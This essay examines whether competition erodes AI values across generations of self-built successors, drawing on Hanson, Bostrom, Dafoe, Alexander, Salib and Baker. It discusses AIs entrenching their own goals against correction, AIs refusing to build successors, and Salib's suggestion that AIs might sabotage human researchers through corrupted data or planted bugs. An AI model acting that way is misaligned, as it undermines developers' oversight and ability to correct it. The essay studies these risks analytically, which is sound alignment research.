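# Whether competition wears away the values of AIs over generations of successors

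## How values could be lost from one generation of AI to the next

Value erosion is the cumulative loss of an agent's original values because competition favours agents that lack them or devote less effort to them. An agent that puts part of its effort into its values has less left for growing, so a rival that puts everything into growing overtakes it. After enough rounds, most agents descend from the rival. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made early versions of this argument about space colonists and future minds in general, and the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that design their own replacements.

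Here, an agent's "values" are whatever its choices steer towards, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program that picks its moves in order to win has winning as a value in this sense.

### Building a successor

People currently build AI models with a great deal of help from earlier models. A successor is an AI that an earlier AI designed or trained, or a modified version of that earlier AI. Each replacement is one generation, and an AI and all its descendants form a lineage.

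Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Anthropic said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, but people still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust. In September, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that it could finish most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI has since rated its GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a first for a released model according to the newsletter Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

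Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes the prospect of each version of Claude building the next without human involvement.

Small cases of self-modification already exist. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that edited its own parameters. It gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and it kept improving for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or were damaged. The survey counts a change as self-improvement only if the next round inherits it. Thinking for longer about one question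 doesn't count, because the model is the same afterwards. Inheritance allows both improvements and mistakes to build up from one round to the next.

### Why an agent would improve itself and guard its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) used one argument to explain both why an AI would build a successor and why it would care what the successor wanted. The argument applies to an AI with nearly any goal. The "drives" are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

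If a robot whose only goal is to play good chess finds a more efficient algorithm, it plays better in every game from then on, so the improvement is worth far more than any single win. Becoming more capable also helps a machine prove theorems, run a warehouse, or pursue almost any other goal.

But a modification that subtly shifts the robot's goal will also affect every later game, and by the robot's present standard all of that later behaviour may be bad. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. Some mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would not object once altered, but beforehand it has every reason to prevent the change, because its future version would burn the books it now loves. So an agent with almost any goal has a reason to make that goal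 explicit, to study itself before altering anything, and to make sure that later versions keep the goal. This is called goal preservation, and it extends to successors, since building a new agent also helps determine what will act in the world later.

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as wanting that stored value to be zero. It might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use, to save storage space. Or it might adopt a taste for costly revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. Omohundro thought these cases were unusual, and perhaps they are, but the revenge case is relevant here because the agent changes its values in response to having rivals.

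Even without the exceptions, the reasoning shows only that an agent has a motive to pass its goal on intact. An agent with a strong motive can still fail, or find that trying would require giving up too much.

### The argument in premises

The case for erosion grants that motive and holds that it is not enough. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A successor's values are hard to check. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour in tests, and they may come apart only in situations that the tests left out.
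2. Checking costs time and computing power.
3. Rivals overtake whoever waits.
4. Successors inherit errors, and pass them on to their own successors.
5. The types that spread are those that spend least on anything except winning.

If all five hold, then over many generations the original values shrink, both within each lineage and across the whole population.

There is some evidence on what checking costs. Huxiu cites a study in which verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Those checks appear to concern performance, where there is a score to compare against. Nobody has a comparable score for values, so the figure gives a sense of scale at best. (A simple baseline in the same study also used about two thirds fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, so a good part of the expense was avoidable.)

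The political scientist Allan Dafoe summarised the claim about rivals in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his view, technology only makes new options available, and military and economic competition forces people to take them. Once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. How strongly this applies to careful checking is less obvious. An AI with the wrong values may also do its job badly, and a builder who wants to win has reason to catch that, so competition squeezes out only the checking that doesn't help to win.

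An AI has reason to preserve whatever goal it has now, so it will try to avoid errors when it builds a successor. But if an AI that loves books mistakenly builds a successor that wants to burn them, the successor has the same reason to preserve its own goal. It will try to build more book-burners, which entrenches the error.

### Error, haste and selection

People often run together three processes that could each change the values in a lineage.

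Suppose that the book-loving agent has all the time it wants, and builds its successor with care. The successor may still come out slightly different, a little fonder of old books than of new ones, say, or keener on paper than on text. This is random copying error. It has no preferred direction, so later errors partly undo earlier ones. If every generation takes one step of equal size in a random direction, the typical distance from the start after 100 generations is about 10 steps, because distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. (Partly undoing is weaker than returning. Values can vary in a great many ways at once, and a lineage that wanders at random among them will hardly ever find its way back to where it began.)

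A builder may choose to skip a full check that it knows would catch an error, because a rival is close behind. This can be sensible by the builder's own values, as some invented numbers show. Suppose two rivals each get one unit of resources if they behave alike. A builder that skips the check loses 1% of its values, so only 99% of its resources go to the right things. If only one builder checks, 5% of a unit moves from it to the other. Against a rival that skips, checking puts 0.95 of a unit toward the right things, and skipping puts 0.99. Against a rival that checks, checking gives 1.00 and skipping gives about 1.04 (99% of 1.05). So both skip and end up with 0.99, though both would have had 1.00 if they had both checked. If this happens every generation, each builder loses a little more of its values each time, and neither gains a lead.

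Haste makes errors larger and more frequent, but selection determines what the unchecked values turn into. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types get copied more than others. Suppose the book-lover's descendants compete, and one spends a tenth of its resources on libraries, another a twentieth, and a third nothing, because of an error that nobody caught. The third has the most left for building successors, so its type makes up more of the next generation, and the same process repeats among its descendants. No agent needs to intend this or even notice it. If every step went in the same direction, values would move 100 steps in 100 generations, compared with about 10 for random errors of the same size.

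Only selection gives the change a steady direction, towards fitness, which here means how much a type gets copied, whatever its moral worth. Error and haste supply variants for selection to act on, but it can also act on lineages that differed from the start. Even if perfect copying kept the book-lover's values from drifting, a rival lineage that never cared for books could still grow faster.

### Two calculations

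Small effects become large ones when they compound. Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of what the last one valued. After 100 generations the share that remains is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. Half is gone after 69 generations. The result is very sensitive to the rate: at 99.9% per generation, about 90% survives the same 100 rounds.

This calculation does not include competition. It assumes that values come in amounts, so that "99% of them" means something, that every generation loses the same fraction, and that nothing restores what is lost. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. If each builder checks its successor only against itself, small losses go unnoticed and add up. If every generation instead checks against a record of the *original* values, and can still read that record as it was meant, a loss in one generation need not carry over into the next. The worth of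 the remaining 37% would also depend on which values survived. An AI that kept its honesty but lost its concern for people might be no good to anyone, while one that lost a few matters of taste would be nearly as good as the original.

For the other calculation, imagine two lineages that copy their values perfectly. One is faithful to some original purpose and pays for it with growth that is 2% slower per generation than that of a careless rival. After 200 generations the ratio of its size to the rival's has fallen to

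0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

of what it was at the start, which is under 2%. If the two began as equals, the faithful lineage now holds about 1.7% of the total. And 2% is a small handicap. For a lineage that doubles in every round, taking 3% longer over each round is enough to produce it.

Here no AI has changed its values at all, yet the original purpose has lost nearly all of its share. The assumptions are that the faithful lineage's handicap never shrinks, that the careless lineage never suffers for its carelessness, and that nobody intervenes. If the careless lineage doubles each generation, the faithful one multiplies by 1.96, so in theory it also becomes enormous. Falling behind is a disaster only where the two compete for the same limited resources, or where the larger can take what the smaller has.

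Neither calculation gives dates, because nobody knows how long a generation of AIs would last. One hundred generations would take 50 years if each lasted six months, but less than two years if each lasted a week.

### The term and the values at stake

The phrase "value erosion" entered the study of AI through Dafoe's work. His research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) lists four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI not fully aligned with human values, and "systematic value erosion from competition". In the fourth, which could happen even if the world avoided the other three, each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing its final values and adapting to the competition to gain more power and wealth. Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey in a footnote for the statement of the risks.

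That definition describes choices inside each actor, like those of the hasty builders above. Dafoe's later wording leans towards selection. *Value erosion*, a reference entry on an online forum, lists a 2019 presentation by Dafoe under that name and takes its definition from a 2020 article, where the danger is that forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) proliferate and lock in bad values. *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter by Dafoe (2022), derives the idea from the more familiar worry that racing developers cut corners on safety. Competitors can trade away other things for performance too, and Dafoe's present-day examples of what global economic competition may be wearing down include privacy and relative equality.

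According to the chapter, the future could move towards what is most adaptive rather than what is good, "for humanity, or in any other sense". In AI lineages, the values at risk may be ones that people gave to an AI, such as honesty or care for human interests, or ones that a misaligned AI came to hold against its makers' wishes. The same five premises would apply to an AI that wanted only to fill the world with paperclips, and its distant successors might not value paperclips at all. This change would do little to help people, since selection would replace that goal with whatever spreads best and has no tendency to restore human values.

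A common objection is that competition has gone on for millennia, yet people are on the whole richer and freer than they were. Dafoe replied that earlier revolutions, such as the turn to farming, did not obviously improve human lives. He added that people may have gained since industrialisation because machines made their labour more productive and states grew strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. Those conditions would no longer hold if AI replaced labour more than it assisted it and governments came to need their citizens less. The reply is plausible but untested, since no one has yet seen those conditions fail. Dafoe was also unsure whether it helps that values erode slowly. A gradual loss leaves time to notice it and coordinate, but it may never seem urgent enough for anyone to act.

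## The original argument that competition strips away whatever does not help to win

The argument first took mathematical form in a paper about aliens, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson asked how colonists would behave after their civilisation had spread between the stars for a very long time. Astronomers had mostly answered from hunches about advanced beings. Some thought that life by its nature fills every available space, and others thought that advanced civilisations would have outgrown the urge to expand. Hanson left the colonists' character open and asked which of them would end up in front.

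### A race for unclaimed space

In the model, space is nearly empty except for scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" that lands at an oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds toward oases farther out. Many seeds die on the way. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. (Hanson thought enforcement would be especially hard where claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.) These unclaimed resources are the "cosmic commons" of the title.

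Each colony chooses how long to grow before it launches, and how far, how fast and how well protected its seeds will fly. The main variables are:

- *s*, the time a colony spends at its oasis before it launches
- *R*, the resources it has built up by then, after paying for launch facilities
- *C*, the cost of one seed, which depends on the seed's speed *v* and its "hardness" *h*, or ability to survive the trip
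- *x*, the distance a seed flies
- *A*, the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight
- *T*, the time from one landing to the next, which is *s* plus the flight time *x*/*v*

A colony can afford R/C seeds, and one in A of them survives, so the average number of survivors per colony is

G = R / (C × A).

The lineage moves a distance x in each period T, so its average speed is x/T. Hanson's central claim is that the colonists at a stable leading edge use whichever strategy gives the highest x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

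To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that colonies at the front wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds, and that one seed in 500 survives. G is then 2, so the lineage doubles every generation. Now suppose one colony happens to launch early, with 600 seeds. It leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average, so its lineage still grows, and its generations are shorter. Its descendants soon get ahead of everyone else and multiply there, forming the new front. The same thing can happen again as long as G stays above 1. It stops when all the spare growth has gone into speed, at which point an average of one seed from each oasis survives to colonise another.

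The race removes whatever slows a lineage, which can include impatience. If the risk of death is the same for every light-year, the fastest strategy is to stay at an oasis until growth there begins to slow. Hanson inferred that the front-runners would therefore not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth, after its long acceleration, had begun to slow. They would also invest heavily in hardening their seeds. Doubling hardness halves the risk per light-year, which reduces the factor by which seeds are lost to its square root, so a million seeds of double hardness are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Once the wave of colonisation has settled into a steady shape, colonists are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with it.

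Hanson's argument doesn't depend on what the first colonists wanted, just as you can estimate how fast the leaders of a marathon are running without knowing why they entered. It assumes only that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the wave of colonization travels long enough before meeting another for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. Over such distances, small differences in speed are enough. If one lineage averages a tenth of the speed of light and another is 1% slower, then after a million years the slower one is 1,000 light-years behind, and the good oases it reaches are already taken.

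Hanson went on to conclude that colonists at the edge would come to value mainly "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". This goes beyond his model, which determines only how the colonists behave. A colonist who wanted something else could race just as hard to have more of it later. The researcher Carl Shulman made roughly this point in reply.

### Behind the frontier

Most colonists eventually suffer a setback and fall behind. Since most of the colonised universe lies behind the front, what they do matters more than what the few leaders do. Hanson argued that if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will put everything into catching up and pass over any resource that grows too slowly to help. He compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This behaviour would also fit what astronomers see, a quiet region full of unused starlight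 and dust with at least one untouched oasis.

Hanson admitted that slower colonists with other preferences might follow. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume the first wave did, because volume grows with the cube of distance (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). These settlers could live on what the first wave had left behind.

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described the same race in words, as a forecast of life in a million years. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Colonists near the front put almost all their resources into growth and travel, and neglect what happens to an oasis once their seeds have left. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants, and meant the forecast as neither a warning nor a recommendation. Most wild animals, and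 most people for most of history, have lived about as hard a life, and the colonists could "still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives".

The chapter also describes when the race could still be stopped. While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, a group that leaves early on its own can expect richer and more advanced pursuers to overrun it later. Once growth and invention slow down, pursuers lose that advantage, and because nothing travels faster than light, those at the front soon get beyond the reach of threats or rewards from home. So coordination has to be in place when interstellar travel becomes possible, and it has to hold even as it gets harder to enforce.

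Hanson also took back a good part of the wildfire. If even a few colonists stay at an oasis after the main launch, they can develop it, and a moderately developed oasis can defend itself for less than an invader would have to spend. The region fills up instead of lying empty. Leaving people behind costs the lineage something, but so little that selection works against it only weakly, and Hanson therefore thought that the behaviour of those who stay "could be somewhat arbitrary". In this version competition fixes behaviour tightly at the front and only loosely in most of the space behind it. Some values could survive there that do nothing to help a colony spread. (They would still have to come from ancestors who had kept up with the race, so anything that slowed those ancestors much would already be missing.)

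### Why past progress proves little

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, makes two objections to the natural response that evolution can't be all that bad at producing good things, since it has so far produced brains, language and science. He calls this response the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist.

Life's long rise from microbes to minds may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent beings evolve. All the intelligent observers then live on the other 0.1%, and they look back on the same unbroken rise they would see if it had been nearly certain. This is an observation selection effect, in which the observers' own existence filters the evidence they can have. Life's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that success was likely, though Bostrom allows that the details of how it happened might provide some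 evidence.

The other objection is that even a reliable trend can end. Traits that gave an advantage in the past may stop doing so, and Bostrom describes two scenarios in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing while what people care about disappears.

Both scenarios start from "uploading", the scanning of a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploads copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate out particular mental abilities and connect them to other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only occasionally rents an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time the others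 outcompete them. The result could be a rich and sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom's objection is that no one would be left to benefit from the wealth, not that the minds would be made of silicon.

This scenario depends on a guess about engineering, because abilities may work best when they develop together in bundles about the size of a human mind. A rented language module would then never fit as well as one's own. Bostrom grants this possibility and replies only that there is no strong reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or send each other large amounts of data.

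In Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive labour, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting were useful to human ancestors, or accompanied traits that were. Bostrom asks why we should expect them to remain useful to beings who live and reproduce quite differently.

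### A temporary exemption

People today seem to be a counterexample, because they have plenty of leisure and the pressures of survival do not decide most of what they do. Bostrom answers that humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which its inherited desires no longer match what would spread its genes. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to spread their genes, rather than a desire for descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve that desire, or a strong dislike of contraception.

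The same mismatch explains why incomes have risen. The economist Thomas Malthus claimed that population grows until it uses up any gain in wealth. For two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, partly because couples want few children and partly because a child takes so long to make and raise. Uploads and AIs would not have the second limit. A copy is an adult at once, and Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less. Even settlers who spread in all directions at the speed of light would add new resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time, and a population that kept doubling would outgrow that. Average income would then fall until nobody could afford to copy any faster.

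Much of the argument's force comes from the claim that people have been out of equilibrium for all of the modern period. This would explain why the present is a poor guide to the future, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But if the claim is true, it also limits what the argument can draw from human history, because the modern period cannot show what the equilibrium is like.

Bostrom considers whether art, play, or even consciousness might survive, despite seeming useless, as displays of qualities that are hard to see directly. Animals and people often prove such qualities by doing things that take a lot of effort or resources. A peacock's tail, for example, is reliable evidence of health because a sickly bird couldn't carry it. Bostrom is doubtful. Much display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly would give better evidence for less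 money, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And many displays have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth in public. So such displays might well continue without preserving anything that people now would want preserved.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents who keep up leisure, consciousness and other worthwhile things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Rivals might outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, as animals do when a better-adapted species moves in. Or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks toward zero.

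Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, since the fitness-maximizers would use up matter and energy that could have gone to something better. How bad it would be depends on what one values. Someone who wants there to be a good civilisation loses little if a thousand others surround it, but almost everything is lost for someone who wants the universe to hold as much happiness as possible. Bostrom also notes that strict property rights might confine the loss to unclaimed resources by protecting whatever the eudaemonic agents already own. But Hanson's race is over unclaimed resources, which still include nearly everything in the universe.

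The damage could start well before any rival wins. A group that foresees its festivals and libraries putting it behind in a century may give them up now. Bostrom points out that such anticipation could produce at once what selection would take ages to produce.

### Traps, and what has held them back

Hanson and Bostrom wrote about the distant future. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much larger audience by finding examples of it in ordinary life. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for outcomes that nobody wants, even though everyone helps to produce them. The essay still shapes the discussion. For example, Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, used it to ask how human values might survive among many competing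 AIs.

Alexander gives fourteen examples. In one, rats arrive on an island with more food than they can eat, and spend their time composing and painting. They breed until food is short. Some rats then give up art to forage more, so fewer of their young die, and after enough generations no rat makes art. In another, parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. Once every family does this, each has the house it would have had anyway, and less time at home. Other examples include arms races, sweatshops, and cancer cells that multiply at the expense of the body.

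Each case has the same structure. Several parties compete for some X, and then get a chance to gain more X by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end, everyone is in about the same position relative to the others as before, but without the thing they gave up.

Alexander's argument covers two different processes. Competition has changed only the behaviour of the parents with second jobs. They still want time with their children, and they would happily go back if a rule made all of them give up the extra job. The rats have lost the value itself, since their last generation has no artists, and even if food became plentiful again, art would not return unless some rat happened to take it up afresh. Alexander writes that the sacrificed value is gone forever, which is true of the rats but not of the parents. In *Video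 and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related complaint that the essay doesn't properly separate competition that hurts everyone from competition in which good values are at a disadvantage.

If traps like these are everywhere, life should be much worse than it is. Alexander names four things that have held the process back, and argues that technology weakens them.

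Spare resources allow waste. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, for example, the creatures that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period, which Hanson has called the "dream time", and that it will end if minds can copy themselves.

Physical limits also restrict what people can gain from cruelty or neglect. A slave-owner who stops feeding slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect that prizes large families must wait nine months for each baby. Drugs, surveillance and machines that can run without rest remove such limits one by one.

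Some competitions also reward giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must please its American customers and offer terms that Ethiopian workers will accept, so competition among plantations does both groups some good. Alexander stresses how easily this can change. Competition could stop benefiting customers if plantations used a pesticide the customers didn't know about, and it could stop benefiting workers if robots could pick the coffee.

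Coordination is the only one of the four reasons that Alexander calls good. Governments, professions, religions and circles of friends all make agreements and punish those who break them. Technology may help, since it lets people find each other and organise. But coordination fails if those who refuse to join hold most of the power, and Alexander expected a superintelligent AI to hold most of it almost by definition.

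*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay-length reply, objects that the argument is pessimistic because it treats people as 100% selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. That seems a fair point about the parents and the arms races, where a few people who value keeping promises for its own sake can make an agreement work. The objection is weaker for the rats, because if being 5% unselfish means a rat gets less food, the unselfish rats leave fewer young and the next generation is slightly closer to 100% selfish.

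### What the argument needs

Selection arguments can also point the other way. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who reasoned that violent civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle a galaxy. Both arguments could be right, since a civilisation might survive its weapons because it was peaceful, then spread, and then lose its slower members to its faster ones. But "whatever helps to win" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the contest. Hanson does specify it, and the model predicts speeds, distances and launch times. Hanson found it hard to predict the colonists' music or even the kinds of minds they would have. The claim that competition would eliminate consciousness also assumes that some unconscious way of doing the same work is more efficient, and Bostrom claimed only that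 nobody can rule this out.

The values also have to be heritable. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says the evolutionary approach assumes enough stability of personality from one generation to the next, enough variation in personality, and enough generations. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose members aim for about eight children per couple. According to the movement's own literature, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that rate held for the movement, each couple would produce 1.6 adults who stayed, fewer than the two needed to replace them, and the movement would shrink despite its birth rate. Bostrom (2009) observes that the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, also lose many of their young but have kept growing because they have about nine children per woman. Poor inheritance therefore slows selection, but stops it only when the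 losses are larger than the advantage in growth.

Very accurate inheritance would seem to stop it too, by removing the variation. Bostrom expects that advanced beings could copy themselves almost without error, and suggests that someone about to alter their own mind might first give a trusted copy the power to undo the change. New variants could still appear as minds grow, learn and combine with others. Forbidding all of that would mean a static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Accurate copying also doesn't remove differences that were there from the start. Bostrom thinks there would surely be some, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to copy themselves without limit.

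Competition's effect on a valued trait also depends on whether the trait slows growth. If it has no effect on growth, selection doesn't remove it, and if it helps, as honesty might help someone who needs trading partners, selection spreads it. Even a trait that slows growth can survive if some agents keep returning to it. Suppose it slows growth by 2% per generation, and in each generation 0.1% of the agents without it take it up again, by accident or by choice. Its share then settles where the gains balance the losses, at about 0.001/0.02, or 5%. Bostrom writes that any flow of agents away from eudaemonic values would need an equal flow back, which is right if the aim is to keep their original share. A much smaller return flow would prevent extinction, as long as it continued.

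Finally, competition eliminates a value only if it lasts until the last carriers of that value are gone. But Hanson assumes that settled oases can defend themselves with few resources. If so, the race in any region ends once every good oasis has an owner, and owners can then use resources in ways that don't help them compete. (Weapons that destroy an oasis from far away might change this, and Hanson thought they could take few enough resources to be practical.) Bostrom describes another way the competition could end. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and in a general war the rival coalitions would bargain for members. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms would then be permanently safe, however inefficient they were. Bostrom saw this as a wasteful way to get what a single ruling power could provide directly. How much a lineage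 loses depends on when the competition ends. The faithful lineage that grew 2% slower than its careless rival would lose only half its relative size if the race stopped after 35 generations instead of 200.

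## The argument applied to AIs that build their successors

Bostrom's uploads multiply by copying themselves, so a new upload starts out with its parent's values. An AI that builds a more capable successor has to make a system different from itself, then find out what values that system has. AI developers already face this difficulty as the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue the goals its builder intended. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would face it too, and that most AIs able to improve themselves would therefore have good reason not to.

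### The builder's alignment problem

Salib starts with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the steel collector begins taking apart the computers its maker runs on. The natural remedy is to give the successor the maker's goal. This looks easier for an AI than for a person, because developers train an AI with an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the AI can copy that formula exactly.

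An AI that copies its values into a successor may still create a rival. Developers usually have to reward an AI only for what it does itself, because an AI rewarded for every paperclip made in the world would learn little about making them. A successor with the same reward formula would want to make paperclips itself, and would compete with its maker for steel.

A formula without this flaw might not work either, because an AI may not learn the goal its formula rewards. It may learn a different goal that went along with the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an AI whose developers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, though half of them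 were useless.

The paperclip AI might likewise have come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor on the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting is quicker, it may come to value casting instead. The successor would score better on the formula than its maker, but the maker never cared about the formula and would think the successor was wasting metal by casting it.

The maker can't copy its love of bending directly into its successor, because nobody wrote that goal down. The goal is spread across billions of parameters, and the maker would have to find it there before putting it into a different system. Salib sees no reason to think this would be much easier for an AI than it is for people.

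Some kinds of self-improvement need no new training. An AI could make a million exact copies of itself, or buy faster hardware. Salib argues that both still carry risks for the AI. If its goal refers to itself ("the metal that *I* bend"), each copy is another competitor, and large groups often behave in ways that no member wants, as corporations do. An AI that ran a thousand times faster would face different opportunities in a world that now seemed slow, and might develop different priorities. These replies seem weaker than the rest of the argument. More copies and faster chips could make an AI much more powerful, and the claim that AIs' goals usually refer to themselves is a guess. A model trained to answer questions might care that people get good answers, whoever gives them.

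### Whether an AI would hold back

Whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. Salib works through all six possible orders. An AI never needs to pause if it learns to align successors before it can build them. If it recognises the risk first and can build successors before it can align them, it will pause until it can.

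Salib thinks this last order is by far the most likely, because the abilities seem to differ in difficulty. Most people can follow the argument that a misaligned AI is dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, people would probably solve it soon too. (That would also remove the first premise of the case for value erosion, that a successor's values are hard to check.) Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human abilities, at least if the choice were left to the AIs.

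AIs have shown little sign of such reluctance so far. Salib found that GPT-4 could explain the risk that one AI poses to another, and much stronger models now do a growing share of the research that produces their replacements. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because those models follow instructions and have little say in what gets built. But it suggests that an AI can describe a risk without treating it as a reason to stop.

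A more general reply is that what most AIs would do doesn't matter much. Suppose 99 out of 100 would refuse to build a more capable successor because they expect it wouldn't serve their goals. Then the hundredth builds it, either because it doesn't care what the successor wants or because it wrongly believes the successor will share its goals.

An AI can have goals without caring whether its successor pursues them, and such an AI need not be very unusual. People already run systems much like it. If you put a language model in a loop, give it some tools, and tell it to speed up a piece of code, it will usually reorder the operations and test the output. It is very unlikely to consider whether someone will use the code to train an AI that competes with it, because its goal ends with the task.

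If each of 100 AIs has a 99% chance of refusing to build a stronger AI, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In practice they wouldn't decide independently, because a million copies of one model would mostly reach the same decision. The number of separate deciders might be closer to the number of AI companies. Salib relies partly on this, arguing that the first AIs able to improve themselves would be few and might cooperate by showing each other their code, or by reasoning that an exact copy will choose as they do. They might also sabotage human researchers, by corrupting their data or planting bugs, to keep anyone else from building a stronger AI.

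Some AIs may refuse to build successors because they are unsure what goals those successors would have. Unless they can also stop less cautious AIs from building, their refusal makes their own values less likely to survive. The whole next generation will then come from builders that cared less about their successors' goals or were worse at predicting them. If successors inherit either trait, fewer of them will refuse to build successors of their own.

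### What repetition adds

A single rushed decision may leave a builder with a bad successor, which will then protect its own goal, as the book-burners would. In the paperclip story, the AI that wants to cast metal would resist a return to bending it, and neither that AI nor its maker wants to go back to the paperclips that the factory owner wanted.

Later checks don't repair this, because each builder compares its successor with itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every builder rejects a successor that has lost more than 5% of its maker's values, and that each successor in fact loses 4%. Every one of them passes. After ten generations the share that remains is

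0.96^10 ≈ 0.66,

so a third of the original values has gone without a single failed check. The same test against the original values would have caught the problem in the second generation, when the total loss reached about 8%.

A permanent record of the original values would make that better test possible, but someone would still have to want to use it. A successor that loves casting may read that its ancestors loved bending and see no reason to change what it loves. Salib points out that people have reacted similarly to learning that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants.

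An AI whose values have changed may even approve of the change. Garrett Baker considers this possibility in *Value drift threat models*. He imagines that developers have partly succeeded, training a highly capable AI with a "thousand shards of desire", or many separate inclinations, one of which is real care for people. The AI then builds successors. It might notice that their values are changing and stop the change. It might notice but be unable to stop it, like an addict trying to quit. Or it might regard the change as correct moral reasoning, as people do when they look back on how their society came to see slavery as abhorrent.

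That comparison is awkward, because the change in attitudes to slavery was an improvement. An AI would say that it now saw things more clearly whether its values had improved or decayed, so you can't find out which has happened by asking it.

Baker also suggests several ways care for people could get lost. Over many successors, the inclinations that last are the ones the environment keeps rewarding, such as building tools, gaining power and becoming more intelligent. An AI that becomes slightly worse at making tools will run into trouble and correct the fault, but nothing outside it corrects a slightly odd idea of caring for people, so each successor may understand "care" a little differently. Even a lineage with no rivals would therefore tend to lose its care for people while keeping the inclinations that are rewarded.

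Other values may be lost when an AI designs its successor. People writing moral philosophy often describe a world without much fun in it, though they care about fun the rest of the time. An AI might leave out things it cares about in the same way. Or a few strong inclinations might dominate the design, so that many weak ones are left out. Some values may also depend on a particular way of thinking and disappear when the AI replaces that way of thinking with a better one.

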